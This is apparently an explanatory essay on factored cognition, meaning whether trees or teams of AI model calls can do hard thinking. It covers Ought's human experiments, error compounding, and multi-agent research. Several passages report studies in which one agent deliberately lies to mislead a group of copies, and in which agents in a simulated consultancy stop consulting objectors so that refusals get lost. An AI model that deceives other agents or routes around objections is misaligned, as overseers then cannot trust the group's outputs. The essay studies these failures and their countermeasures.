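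Wentworth made a similar argument about "sandwiching", a type of experiment that the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed. A person who lacks some expertise works with a model that has it, and together they try to match a human expert. Wentworth compared them to a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract. He expects the contract to be much better if the owner knows contract law, and said that centuries of practice have produced no good general solution to this problem. Another reader replied that the difficulty may lie in communication between two human brains. In chess, people working with programs beat both the best people and the best programs for a time, but eventually the human contribution only made the program's moves worse.

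### Knowing whose work helped

Credit assignment means working out which contributions made a result good or bad. Without it, an organisation can't tell which workers to trust or which way of dividing the task to use again. Wentworth considers credit assignment one of the main limits on organisations.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI safety, thought economic theory suggested a different cause. Economists' models of why firms exist and markets fail assume that people have conflicting interests. If everybody wanted the same thing, most of the inefficiency in these models would disappear. Everyone in a real company has a reason to exaggerate their own contribution, whereas copies of one person do not compete with each other. Labour in an unlimited tree is also nearly free, so it could include coordinators wherever they were useful.

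Wentworth had read the same kind of theory and drawn the opposite conclusion. Prices give people a reason to behave well, but they also show people what their actions cost others, which is useful even in a group that shares one goal. A commenter gave the example of a shared house early in the Covid pandemic, where residents had spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They then let everyone do as they liked and pay the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they brought home. The residents trusted each other's figures, but the charge still saved a great deal of argument.

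Wei Dai accepted the example but replied that finding out such costs only takes labour, which matters little where labour is free. Wentworth answered that the start-ups he had worked for still had plenty of coordination problems, though they had only about 20 employees, who hardly ever tried to manipulate who got credit. He added that real institutions spend only a modest part of their budgets on coordinators, which suggests to him that adding more soon stops helping. The start-ups are good evidence that shared goals are not enough to prevent coordination problems. The budgets are weaker evidence about a tree of model calls, because good coordinators are extremely expensive to hire, as Wentworth acknowledged, while copying one in a tree costs almost nothing.

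Agents built from language models make it possible to study credit assignment without careers or salaries, and researchers still find it hard. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a decisive error as a step whose correction would have turned a failed run into a success. Several steps can meet this definition, so the target is the earliest:

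i* = the smallest i for which correcting step i makes the run succeed.

In Ought's multiplication example, suppose the worker who multiplies 50 by 5,019 returns 205,950 instead of 250,950. The worker who adds the parts then gets 1,716,669, which is 45,000 too low. The error becomes visible in the sum, and correcting the sum would fix the result, but the earliest decisive error is in the product. With only three multiplications, anybody can find the error by checking each of them. *DCFA* (2026) explains that the search is harder in a team of agents because each agent sees only part of the information, the agents have different roles, and their results depend on one another in complicated ways.

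The step that caused a failure is easier to find in a call tree than in a company, because a program can store the input and output of every call, change one answer and rerun the rest. Rerunning calls takes a lot of compute, and *Who Broke the System?* (2026) instead has a model read the record and estimate which correction would have made the run succeed. Both approaches assume that somebody knows the run failed, which is often not the case for a thirty-year forecast or a new piece of alignment research.

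### What changes when the workers are copies

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, gave four reasons why a bureaucracy of AI systems might do better than a human one. People in ordinary bureaucracies often don't share their organisation's goals. One well-designed protocol can serve every copy of a model. Repeated amplification imitates organisations far larger than any that people have built. Outsiders also don't burden an AI bureaucracy with rules the way they burden a large agency or company.

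Wentworth asked why models that imitate people would have different goals from people. Shah was imagining a model that does its task about as well as a person but lacks a person's other wants. He thought that producing such a model was the hard part, and that it was a separate problem from whether a bureaucracy of them would work. He also thought that identical copies would have less office politics even if they had ordinary human wants.

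Wentworth accepted the argument about protocols. A human organisation has to train each person in an elaborate procedure, while for copies of a model somebody has to work it out only once. Shah had correctly predicted poor results for an experiment in which people passed a programming problem along in short shifts, but thought they might have done much better with a procedure agreed in advance. Wentworth replied that if the scheme depends on this advantage, its supporters should say so and make testing protocols on people a high priority. He credited Ought with having done some of this.

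A protocol that every copy shares can also fail everywhere at once. When Shen and colleagues built their simulated consultancy from copies of GPT-5 Mini, it did much worse than a single agent because the model could not reliably follow instructions such as the format for emails. With Claude Opus 4.1, they tried 90 versions of the consultancy, varying the structure, roles and contacts and using between 3 and 16 agents. The gap in ethics between teams and single agents depended little on the structure. However, these were common arrangements, and none was designed specifically to pass a project's limits down to every worker, so they don't show what the best protocol could achieve.

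Shah's argument about size rests on repeated doubling. If each agent can ask two sub-questions, 100 rounds of amplification and distillation approximate a bureaucracy of

2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ workers,

though Shah expected the approximation to be fairly bad. Wentworth replied that the problems of bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. One could always hope that everything changes at some enormous size, but one could say that about any failing method. Shah agreed that size helps only if a small group beats an individual, a medium group beats a small one, and so on. He was optimistic about the first step because small human teams often do well.

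Diminishing returns alone would not defeat Shah's argument. A commenter guessed, from a handful of mostly programming projects, that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size. By that rule, the 10,101 people in Ought's thought experiment would work only about 100 times as fast as one person, so their 2,500 hours of work would achieve what one person could in 25. But 2¹⁰⁰ workers would still be 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, times as fast as one. Wentworth can be right about very large trees only if extra workers at some point add nothing or do harm. Nobody in the discussion had evidence about groups close to that size.

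Wentworth suggested that the people running the scheme might themselves impose harmful rules on it, such as requiring all reasoning to stay readable. Shah was unsure about that example, but he expected AI developers to think much harder about the feedback they give than outsiders do about the rules they impose on agencies.

Wentworth also conceded that copying people could change a great deal, and that a small team of copies of himself would do far better than he does alone. He objected to organising the copies in a tree, and would rather have them form small teams that talk freely, write on shared forums and offer rewards for solving problems. That arrangement gives up most of the isolation that the factored cognition hypothesis requires.

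### Messages that spread because they persuade

Wentworth's most distinctive argument would apply even if the work were divided well. It draws on *Unconscious Economics*, an essay that distinguishes three ways incentives change behaviour. People may respond deliberately, they may unconsciously repeat what was rewarded, or the incentive may select for people who already do what it rewards. For example, if video makers earn money by the view, those who happen to like sensational titles will tend to stay in business, even if none of them chose the titles to earn more.

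Messages in a call tree go through the same kind of selection. Imagine a tree that has to decide whether a city should build a tram line. The top worker has five workers below it, and each of those has five more, so there are 25 at the bottom. One of the 25 ignores its question and writes, in error, that the bridge on the route is about to collapse and the council must be told at once. The worker above it has five notes to condense and gives most of its summary to the bridge, because nothing else in the notes seems as urgent. The top worker then reads four paragraphs about fares and passengers and one about the bridge, and it bases its answer on the false warning, although no worker meant to mislead it.

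The effect grows with the height of the tree. Suppose a share p of the messages at one level are false alarms, and each worker above reads five messages and passes on the substance of one. Let f be the chance that it passes on an alarm if it has received at least one. The share of alarms at the next level is then

p′ = f × (1 − (1 − p)⁵).

If 1% of the bottom messages are alarms and f is 80%, the share rises to 3.9% one level up, 14.5% at the top of the 25-worker tree, and 43% at the top of a tree with 125 workers at the bottom. If workers chose among the five at random, f would be about 20% and the share would stay close to 1%. So while alarms are rare, even a slight preference for or against them compounds with each level. If checking reduces f to 10%, the share roughly halves at each level.

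This calculation assumes that each worker chooses one message. Christiano wanted workers to weigh answers to different questions instead of picking the most convincing one, and he had himself named ideas that spread easily as one of the problems he was struggling with. But a worker with a short prompt still has to leave things out, and it is more likely to keep whatever catches its attention. Wentworth added that people tend to unintentionally withhold evidence against their own answers, which makes those answers even more convincing. In a very large tree, the few messages that reach the top have been selected from an enormous number.

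Wentworth thought that frequent experiments would help a lot, because false messages would then sometimes fail a test. He also expected copies of himself to watch for this kind of selection. But he noted that most people probably think an organisation of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and that most of them are probably wrong.

### False claims in groups of identical models

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) measures how a false claim spreads among copies of one model when none of them is set up to deceive. Three copies discussed a question for up to five rounds, after one, two or all of them had read a false passage that pointed to a wrong answer. The questions tested common sense, moral judgment and factual knowledge, and the models were Llama 3.3, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B.

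For a model working alone, a relevant false passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. The passage's style had little effect, as rewriting the same falsehoods as rumours, propaganda, conspiracy theories and so on changed the odds of an error by at most about a third. In groups with one misinformed copy, the others were no more likely to switch to its answer than to the answer of any other copy that disagreed with them. Its answer spread because it disagreed with 50% to 93% of the others, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed copy. The others adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

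These results count against a simple version of Wentworth's argument, in which false messages win because they are better written. They are less of a problem for his claim about large trees, because that claim concerns the best of a vast number of messages, and eight styles are a tiny sample. The results also suggest that a false belief would do more damage in a worker that combines answers than in one at the bottom of a call tree. Under one of the two rules that Becker and colleagues tested, the last speaker's answer became the group's answer, and a worker that combines answers has similar power.

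Discussion did not protect a group with one misinformed copy. Becker and colleagues compared each discussion with a vote among three copies that answered separately, keeping the number that had read the false passage the same. In such groups, discussion was never significantly better, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models when the group decided by vote. It helped only when at least two of the three copies were misinformed, and even then not for every model and task. The debates used only passages that two of the three tested models had judged misleading. These did more harm than the average passage, so ordinary errors would probably do less harm.

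Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) added a deliberate liar in *When Truth Is Distributed*. Five copies of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Grok 4.5 had to work out where an object ended up after several moves. Each had seen only some of the moves, but together they had enough information. In one story, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle, and finally back to the pantry. Hannah and Lucas both see the last move, and in the honest version both report it. In the other version, Hannah claims the turnip later went back into the bottle.

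When everyone was honest, a majority of the four copies other than Hannah's found the right location in 72.5% of runs. Over three quarters of individual answers had been "unknown" before the copies exchanged reports, so this is good evidence that identical models can combine partial knowledge. With one liar, the figure fell to 14.2%, and about half of the failures ended in a majority for the false location. Most of the damage came when the copies first read each other's reports. Three rounds of discussion then mainly turned uncertainty into agreement on the false location.

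The remaining copies mentioned the liar's report and the honest witness's about equally often, but 71% of their statements accepted the location in the false report, and only 25% accepted the location in the true one. Hannah's lie is compatible with what Lucas saw, because the turnip could have moved again afterwards, so a reader who assumes that both are honest should believe her. The lies in the other stories also made an outdated location look current, so the result doesn't show that models are more likely to accept a report simply because it is false. It does suggest that a false message can spread without being exciting if nothing the other workers know contradicts it, and workers who each see one small piece know little that could contradict it.

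The lie also misled the group when the liar was absent from the discussion. In a version with GPT-5.5, one copy submitted its report and left before the discussion began. The remaining four found the truth in 78% of runs when that report was empty, and in 31% when it contained the lie. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes a similar problem in larger networks, where honest agents remember fabricated claims and publish them again. A worker in a call tree remembers nothing between calls, so it can't repeat a false claim from memory, but it can still pass the claim up the tree in its answer.

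Selection can also remove warnings. In the consultancy that Shen and colleagues built, agents stopped writing to other agents that objected. The agent that wrote the final version therefore heard mostly from those that had gone ahead, and was less likely to refuse. No agent had to plan this. A call tree could lose a refusal in the same way if the worker above treats it as a missing answer and asks another copy.

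Some countermeasures are easy to add. In Becker and colleagues' groups, one sentence warning that extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when every copy had read the false passage and the group decided by vote. The warning did not measurably lower accuracy when the passage was true. An extra copy that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never helped, apparently because the others had already stated their answers. Yan and colleagues added three observers with no first-hand knowledge to the discussion. Majorities for the false location fell by 90%, but majorities for the true one fell too, so the observers mostly made the groups less certain.

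Yan and colleagues recommend separating first-hand evidence from repetition and checking where each claim came from. In a call tree, ordinary code could do part of this by labelling each claim with the call that first produced it. If three of the five paragraphs given to a worker mentioned the dangerous bridge, the labels could then show it that all three mentions came from a single call.

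## Whether hard thinking can be done by workers who never see the whole

Wentworth drew his evidence from companies and armies, where people usually know what the organisation is for. Ought tested people under conditions closer to Christiano's scheme, and later researchers ran comparable tests on models. These tests bear on three separate questions. Can workers carry out a known method in pieces? Can they find a good way to divide a problem if nobody gives them one? And can a tree arrive at a new concept that no single worker holds, as Yudkowsky's Hessian-free challenge demands? A tree that uses a known method to multiply large numbers perfectly could still be useless for research.

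### Programming in ten-minute shifts

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran an experiment for Ought in which people wrote programs in relay. Each player had ten minutes with a code editor and a shared document for notes, then was replaced by a new player who had seen none of the work before their turn. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of automatically checked puzzles that need both a mathematical idea and a working program. One of the simpler ones asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

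In total, 103 programmers spent 48 hours on 40 problems. Twenty-five of the problems had chains of more than five people, and the programmers solved four of these.

The players divided their time among many problems, so this failure is less clear than it looks. Near the end of the experiment, Ought (2018) counted 281 turns, or about seven turns (70 minutes) per problem. The average problem got roughly as much time as one person would have needed to solve it. Most problems remained unsolved, so nobody knows how much longer the relay would have taken.

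In the longest chain, 41 players worked for nearly seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers and made substantial progress, but did not solve it. One line of their code recorded the first digit of a number as "False", which probably contributed to the failure. This bug was still there after the last player's turn. The program had become too large and complicated for anyone to find it easily in ten minutes. On another problem, players came within 0.00000001 of the right answer after 13 attempts.

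The notes made a big difference. One player remembered receiving ten pages of them with no clear next step, and sometimes needed the whole ten minutes to read. The same player got furthest when the notes described a job that did not require understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was harder to hand over, because it often required understanding both the problem and the program.

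Each worker took part only briefly, but could read the original problem and everything earlier players had written, if they had time. The experiment therefore tests Christiano's time limit more than it tests self-contained sub-tasks.

Goldhaber and his colleagues drew no strong conclusion. Most players were new to this way of working and might have improved with practice. Skill varied so much that some players could not have solved the problems alone, so their failures may not have been caused by splitting the work. Players also had no good way to tell whether earlier players had introduced bugs, as they sometimes had. Nobody ran a proper comparison with people working alone.

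Before anyone had played, Shah predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as one person to solve a hard problem. If one person needed about five hours, the relay would need over 250 hours, or 1,500 players. His intuition was that they would never finish unless one of them was an expert who could solve the problem within ten minutes. A 45-minute problem seemed much more feasible to him, but he thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the first four, work out the answer, and leave the others to write the code.

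A relay that succeeded in this way would count as a success but would not show that people can split an insight. We can't tell how often this happened from the total of four solved problems. On at least one problem, Prize Strings, players did build on each other's work and got the right answer in three attempts. Shah later wrote that he would have been significantly more optimistic with 30 minutes per person, even on somewhat harder problems.

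### Splitting questions between people

Players in the relay could choose whether to divide the work, but participants using Ought's web application Mosaic had to. Each participant saw only one question in the tree and could either answer it or put sub-questions to others. In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In nearly all of them, the group worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of work.

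The groups needed at least one to two hours to answer questions in pieces that one person could answer in five to ten minutes, so they finished only a few. Ought was still confident that the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and it suspected that the sessions had not yet reached the hard part.

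The 90-second limit had made people frantic, so Ought became more interested in limiting how much each worker could read and write, for instance to 400 characters. It also added "oracles", participants with full information and unlimited time who directly answered the sub-questions that seemed certain to be solvable. Oracles save a lot of work, but any tree that uses them depends on a guess about which questions people could have answered in pieces.

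Even so, Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that tasks of any interesting complexity required extremely large trees. In March 2019, Ought therefore switched from dividing the task to dividing the evaluation of finished answers. A judge had to decide what the writer of a music review thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, which was never the whole review. Two experts had read the whole review, and one answered honestly while the other tried to pass off a wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions, and the experts gave rival answers to each. A fresh judge then decided which of the two was honest, and could ask further questions if necessary. The experts could lie about anything except quotations and their positions in the text.

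These trees also grew. One ran for over two months, with 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments for 22 participants, without reaching an answer. Ought had not yet shown by then that the method worked reliably.

Ought had also expected good strategies to emerge as more people played to win, but they mostly did not. Many of the ways players divided questions depended on the rules of the game or on the texts being music reviews. Ought concluded that a few people would have to work on strategies in concentrated periods, and that training in probability and logic would help. This is the most direct human evidence on whether workers can work out for themselves how to divide a question well, and it is discouraging. It counts less against model calls, which can all share one carefully designed protocol.

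### Judging an argument one step at a time

In its next experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) no longer asked participants to work out how to split the task. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim with sub-claims, each supported by short quotations. A second expert added quotations against each step. Participants who had not read the review judged single steps. One might see a sub-claim with its quotations, while another saw the main claim with its sub-claims. The claim passed only if every step did.

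The analysis covers 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. People who saw only the main claim could not tell true claims from false ones, and their median estimate was 50% for both. Accuracy reached 65% with the claim and quotations, and 69% with sub-claims in between. The version with sub-claims rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but also 14 of the 24 true ones. Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate.

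Even these modest gains may be overstated. Participants disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depended on how Ought combined their estimates. Ought chose the rule for combining them in each version after seeing the data, and three other rules gave results between 55% and 67%. Ought says the results do not show a significant difference between the versions with and without sub-claims.

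Some of the errors show what a judge can miss without seeing the whole text. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, which was clear from the full review. It mentioned, for example, that one of them was a college graduate. But the clues were scattered over a text that could be up to 5,000 characters long, and the second expert could answer only with quotations of up to 200 characters. In other cases, the sub-claims appeared to support the claim but left out one part of it, and the judges did not notice.

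Ought expected larger trees to help, because the experts could then break up steps that were still too complicated. Larger trees may help with gaps in the arguments, but it is less clear that they would help with a meaning that no single sentence carries, as when a reviewer praises a film only through the way they describe its scenes. Either way, the experts who divided the arguments had read everything, so only the checkers worked without seeing the whole.

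### Known methods in small steps

The evidence is much better for methods that somebody already knows. In 2018, Derek Elkins at Ought built a question-answering system that stored a person's steps and reused them. Elkins had it evaluate two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. The steps it stored from those two examples let it evaluate every later expression without help. A finite number of small human actions can therefore be enough to define a general-purpose computer, if the person knows how the computer should work.

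Language models made it possible to run such tests without people. EleutherAI, a research group, gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic problems such as (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1 and had it either answer at once or simplify one operation at a time. In a harder test, computing a function required two values of a simpler function, each of which required two more values. Separate model calls first listed the values needed and later combined them. The table gives the share of correct answers.

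| Levels | Nested sum, answered at once | Nested sum, in steps | Branching functions, answered at once | Branching functions, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% | 2.8% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Splitting helped at every level, though accuracy fell quickly as the problems grew. To check whether the model merely benefited from a longer text, EleutherAI padded the nested sums with blanks to the same length. The padding made the answers slightly worse, so the steps themselves must have helped.

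The benefit disappeared with word problems. GPT-3 got 21% to 22% of multiple-choice questions from a collection called MathQA right, with or without worked solutions in its prompt, and guessing would have given 20%. EleutherAI blames errors in the collection and conceptual leaps that the worked solutions do not spell out, such as knowing that distance equals speed times time. Also, no single procedure solves all the problems. GPT-3 is long obsolete and its scores are not evidence about current models, but in these tests splitting helped only when the prompt laid down the procedure rather than leaving the model to find one.

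### What the theorem on recursion assumes

The proof by Yang and colleagues that a call tree can carry out any computation concerns known methods in their most general form. Their theorem on recursion depth also explains what the tree needs in order to do so. With S again standing for the number of tokens that fit into one call, it reads

TIME(2^O(S)) ⊆ RM(O(S), ∞, ∞).

The two infinity signs mean that calls can be nested to any depth and can produce any amount of text. In the ideal case, a few more tokens of room in each call are enough to double the length of the computation the tree can handle.

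The unlimited nesting is essential, because with a fixed number of levels the tree can solve only the problems that a computer could solve with about S units of memory. A single model can do the same by regularly summarising its work and deleting the rest. A tree of two or three levels, like those in many practical pipelines, therefore has no advantage in principle over a single model that works this way, although it may be faster or easier to read.

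A simplified version of the proof shows why the nesting gets so deep. To find out what one cell of a computer's memory holds after step 20, a worker asks what that cell and its two neighbours held after step 19. The three workers who get those questions each ask three more about step 18, and so on back to the start. The bottom level has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, questions, although the whole tree contains only 441 different ones. Storing the answers would remove most of the repetition, as Yang and colleagues note, but their basic model has nowhere to store them.

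The theorem assumes that every call works as designed, that each call has room for all the input it must read, and that time is unlimited. Recursive language models for long documents partly avoid the second condition by letting calls fetch slices of the input. Somebody must also already know the method. With the same room per call and the same depth, a more elaborate management program around the calls can do no more in principle than plain calling and returning.

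The researchers' experiments have the same restriction, because the models learned from records of search methods that were already known. One model learned to test whether any combination of true and false values satisfies all the conditions in a logic puzzle. It tried one value at a time and went back when it hit a contradiction. It got 98% of easy puzzles right, 95% of medium ones, and 64% of hard ones, which it had not seen in training. On the hard puzzles, guessing gives 50% and GPT-4o got 49%. Every call also received the complete original puzzle, so every worker could see the whole problem.

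The second experiment used Go on a four-by-four board. A tiny model had to reproduce the search that an exact program uses to show who can force a win. When the search was longer than any in training, the recursive model reproduced it correctly 38.5% of the time, compared with 1% for a model that kept everything in one text and 5.6% for one that could delete parts of its text. This is good evidence that separate small contexts help a model follow a method for longer, though the method itself came from the exact program.

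### Finding the next question

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, argued that ordinary understanding already works by decomposition. Most people cannot see at a glance what 12 × 17 is, so they work out 10 × 17, then 2 × 17, and add 170 + 34 to get 204. People do the same with less tidy problems. Somebody choosing a present might first ask what the friend enjoys, notice that the friend knows more about that hobby than they do, and then ask what the friend has complained about lately.

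Harth concluded that Christiano's tree of workers would probably not work, even though it seems at first only to spread over many workers what one mind does anyway. A person who thinks for a long time switches constantly between asking and answering, and each answer improves the next question. A worker with an hour can switch only a limited number of times, even if the answers from the workers below are excellent.

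Harth offers a rough model in which each answer increases the thinker's progress by a fixed share c, so that after t questions progress has grown by a factor of

(1 + c)ᵗ.

Suppose a worker asks 20 questions and each one increases its progress by 50%, so that its progress grows about 3,300-fold in total. A lone thinker who gains a thousandth as much from each question, or 0.05%, would need about 16,200 questions to catch up. At five seconds a question, that would take less than a day, and after that the lone thinker's lead would grow without limit.

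The worker could also ask the tree which question to ask next. Harth replies that finding the perfect questions is about as hard as solving the problem, and that the best question usually depends on what the worker has just learned.

A better way round the limit is to write down the state of the problem and pass it to a fresh worker. The proof for shallow trees by Yang and colleagues uses this kind of handover. The number of switches between asking and answering then has no fixed limit, but everything learned so far has to fit into the notes. Harth considers this a serious obstacle in its own right. A skill that takes hundreds of examples to acquire does not fit into a message. A worker may also leave out a side remark that matters more to the whole task than the answer does, and the worker above will have no sign that it is missing.

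In the relay, some people needed their entire turn to read the notes. A model can read ten pages in seconds, so handovers should take much less time in a tree of model calls, though anything left out of the notes is still lost. Harth's argument is therefore strong against people who have ten minutes each, but less so against model calls that can read and write long records.

Harth gave an 85% chance that Ought would not get people to solve something like the hardest exercise in a textbook they did not know, with each person working for at most 30 minutes. Ought's list of its work on factored cognition, which runs to September 2022, includes no such demonstration. But a reader pointed out that a small number of people were unlikely to manage this without extra tricks, and that Ought probably had not expected them to. The lack of a demonstration is therefore weak evidence about much larger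 trees.

Early attempts to have models split the questions also had weak results. In 2019, Ought trained GPT-2 to break down estimation questions. People had divided the question of how many cells are in an adult frog of a certain species, for example, into the volume of the frog and the volume of a cell. The model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. GPT-2 also split questions such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools was founded last, searched for answers to the parts, and got about 30% of the final answers right. Ought called this initial, weak evidence that training could work.

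Harth was more hopeful about debate, where a capable model supplies the split and the judge only has to check it. In one of Harth's examples, a proof in university algebra contains the claim

λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾.

A judge can confirm this step with school mathematics, without knowing what the proof is about, but somebody who understands the proof must first isolate it, as the experts did in the film-review experiment. Debate can therefore succeed even if workers who never see the whole cannot divide it.

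### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Teams of agents have since solved open research problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It shows that, under a smooth outside force, a fluid that starts at rest can reach infinite speed in a finite time. About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model found the proof in 88 hours. Another model took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

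Factored cognition is meant for agents who, in Ought's words, "don't know the big picture". The public information about the OpenAI team does not fit that description well, although its work looks at first like Christiano's bureaucracy.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that staff gave separate groups of agents different versions of the complete problem. In two versions the task was to prove that the fluid always behaves well, and in two it was to find a counterexample. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without friction in some 50 hours, staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes from other problems and put the new solution into their prompts. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on, including to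 the group that went on to find the proof.

People therefore made at least some of the main divisions, and each group worked on a whole version of the problem. Within a group, agents could send one another messages, run code, and read a stored copy of the internet. Workers in a strict call tree can do these things only if the program allows it. The announcement does not explain how the 10,000 agents divided the work among themselves, or whether each of them saw the full problem.

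The totals give a few hints. The Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion tokens of output and 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 agents had done all of it, the average would be

130 billion ÷ 10,000 = 13 million tokens and 2.7 million ÷ 10,000 = 270 messages per agent,

or roughly 48,000 tokens for every message. This looks like long stretches of separate work with occasional contact, not like workers who each answer one short question. It does not settle how long an agent lasted. The figure of 10,000 refers to agents running at the same time, so short-lived agents may have replaced one another, and other groups may have produced part of the output.

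Anthropic had swarms of agents build text-based fantasy games over 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could use a shared forum and code repository. In some runs, Anthropic prompted the agents just to form teams, while in others it prescribed the teams and roles. Anthropic reports that coordination gets much harder when agents depend on one another's work, as they do in large software projects. Coordination was hard in these swarms even though the agents had far more shared information than workers in a call tree do.

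An earlier mathematical result came from a setup closer to a tree with one worker at the top. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Claude did not prove it at that time, but raised the share of these zeros known to lie on the line from about 42% to more than 66%. It produced over 600 initial ideas, coordinated about 60 subagents and wrote about 31 million tokens.

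One model directed that work and presumably knew its aim. If the subagents had written all the text, they would have averaged about half a million tokens each, far more than a brief answer to a narrow question. The published account does not make clear how much of the problem each subagent saw.

Gusev and Bernal Neira ran swarms of off-the-shelf coding agents on topics in optimisation and physical science. They supplied a scope, literature and tools, but no scientific ideas, and required a fresh agent to review every result. They have checked part of the output and found no major scientific error. A fresh reviewer is useful because it does not share the earlier agents' train of thought, but it reviews a whole result, unlike a worker who sees one fragment.

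Mathematicians have since used AI on harder problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists the proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026. That same month, Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof that fluids can reach infinite speed without any outside force, a harder case than OpenAI's. When the notes appeared, nobody had independently checked the fluid proof, and its numerical part was still unreleased. The Riemann proof shows what a model can do with a mathematician's guidance, but readers can't tell from a finished proof or its Lean version whether anyone split the thinking into self-contained pieces.

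### Ideas that no single worker holds

The Navier–Stokes proof also relied heavily on earlier work, a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They combine an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a solution that reaches infinite speed. The prize problem requires a smooth force, but in their own results the combined force was no longer smooth. The agents found a way to keep it smooth.

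That step took more than carrying out a known method, since the two people who knew the method best had not managed it. But the central idea came from two mathematicians who had worked on it for years and understood the whole. The agents also had access to the mathematical literature, whereas the workers in Yudkowsky's challenge have one day and know no mathematics beyond algebra.

Mathematicians can also check a proof without knowing where its ideas came from. Claude's 600 initial ideas resemble the wide search that Christiano had in mind for creative insights, but the evaluators are less likely to be misled. Lean rejects an invalid proof however persuasive it seems, though people still have to make sure that the proof states the right theorem. Research on alignment or public policy has no such checker, so success in mathematics doesn't show that the same approach would be safe there.

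Some evidence from people suggests useful designs can arise without anyone understanding them. The organisers of the relay pointed to an experiment in which each person used a tool and could pass the next person only limited information about using it. Strategies improved from person to person without people understanding why they worked, and passing on a theory could even make the next person do worse, perhaps because they experimented less. However, such progress depends on being able to try a tool and see at once whether it works better. It is also the kind Yudkowsky feared, because no participant could explain what the chain had produced.

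Nobody has shown a tree of short-lived workers, each seeing only its own part of the task, reaching a difficult concept that none of them could have grasped. The team of agents that worked on Navier–Stokes might have done something like this, or a single agent might have found the decisive step alone over millions of tokens of reasoning. The agents' messages and reasoning could show which happened. OpenAI announced the release of the proof and its Lean version, but neither records how the agents found it.

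## Whether errors multiply along the chain or can be corrected

A task can divide cleanly and still fail because some calls go wrong. The proof by Yang and colleagues assumes calls that never fail, and no language model is that reliable. Whether large trees are practical therefore depends on how often a single call makes an error and whether the rest of the system can correct it.

### How errors multiply

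Suppose a task has s steps, each of which succeeds with probability p if the steps before it have succeeded. If a single failure ruins the task, the chance of success is

p × p × … × p = pˢ.

With p = 0.99 and s = 100, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so a task of 100 steps will probably fail even though each step is right 99% of the time. At the same accuracy, if every call in a tree had to be right, a tree of 37 calls would succeed 69% of the time and a tree of 187 calls only 15%.

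Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a hopeful conclusion from the same law. The number of steps H that a model can complete with probability q is

H = ln q ÷ ln p.

For an even chance of success, this gives about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and about 693 at p = 0.999. Raising p by less than one percentage point, which would barely show in a test of single steps, makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

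The law applies if every step must be right and nothing later repairs a mistake. Multiplication in parts meets both conditions, because one wrong partial product makes the total wrong. Many plans are similar. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on AI agents, cites a test in which GPT-4 planned multi-day trips. Only 0.6% of its plans satisfied all the constraints, though it satisfied any single constraint far more often.

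The law overstates the chance of failure for tasks that tolerate some mistakes. One wrong verdict in the 40-claim example barely changes a percentage score, and a wrong answer about creatine's side effects need not spoil a paragraph about cognition. The law also doesn't hold if the system can notice a mistake and go back, or outvote it before moving on.

### Voting on each step

A program can ask the same question in separate calls until one answer has k more votes than any other. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) use this rule in a system called MAKER, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They analyze the worst case, in which each call is right with probability p and all wrong calls give the same answer.

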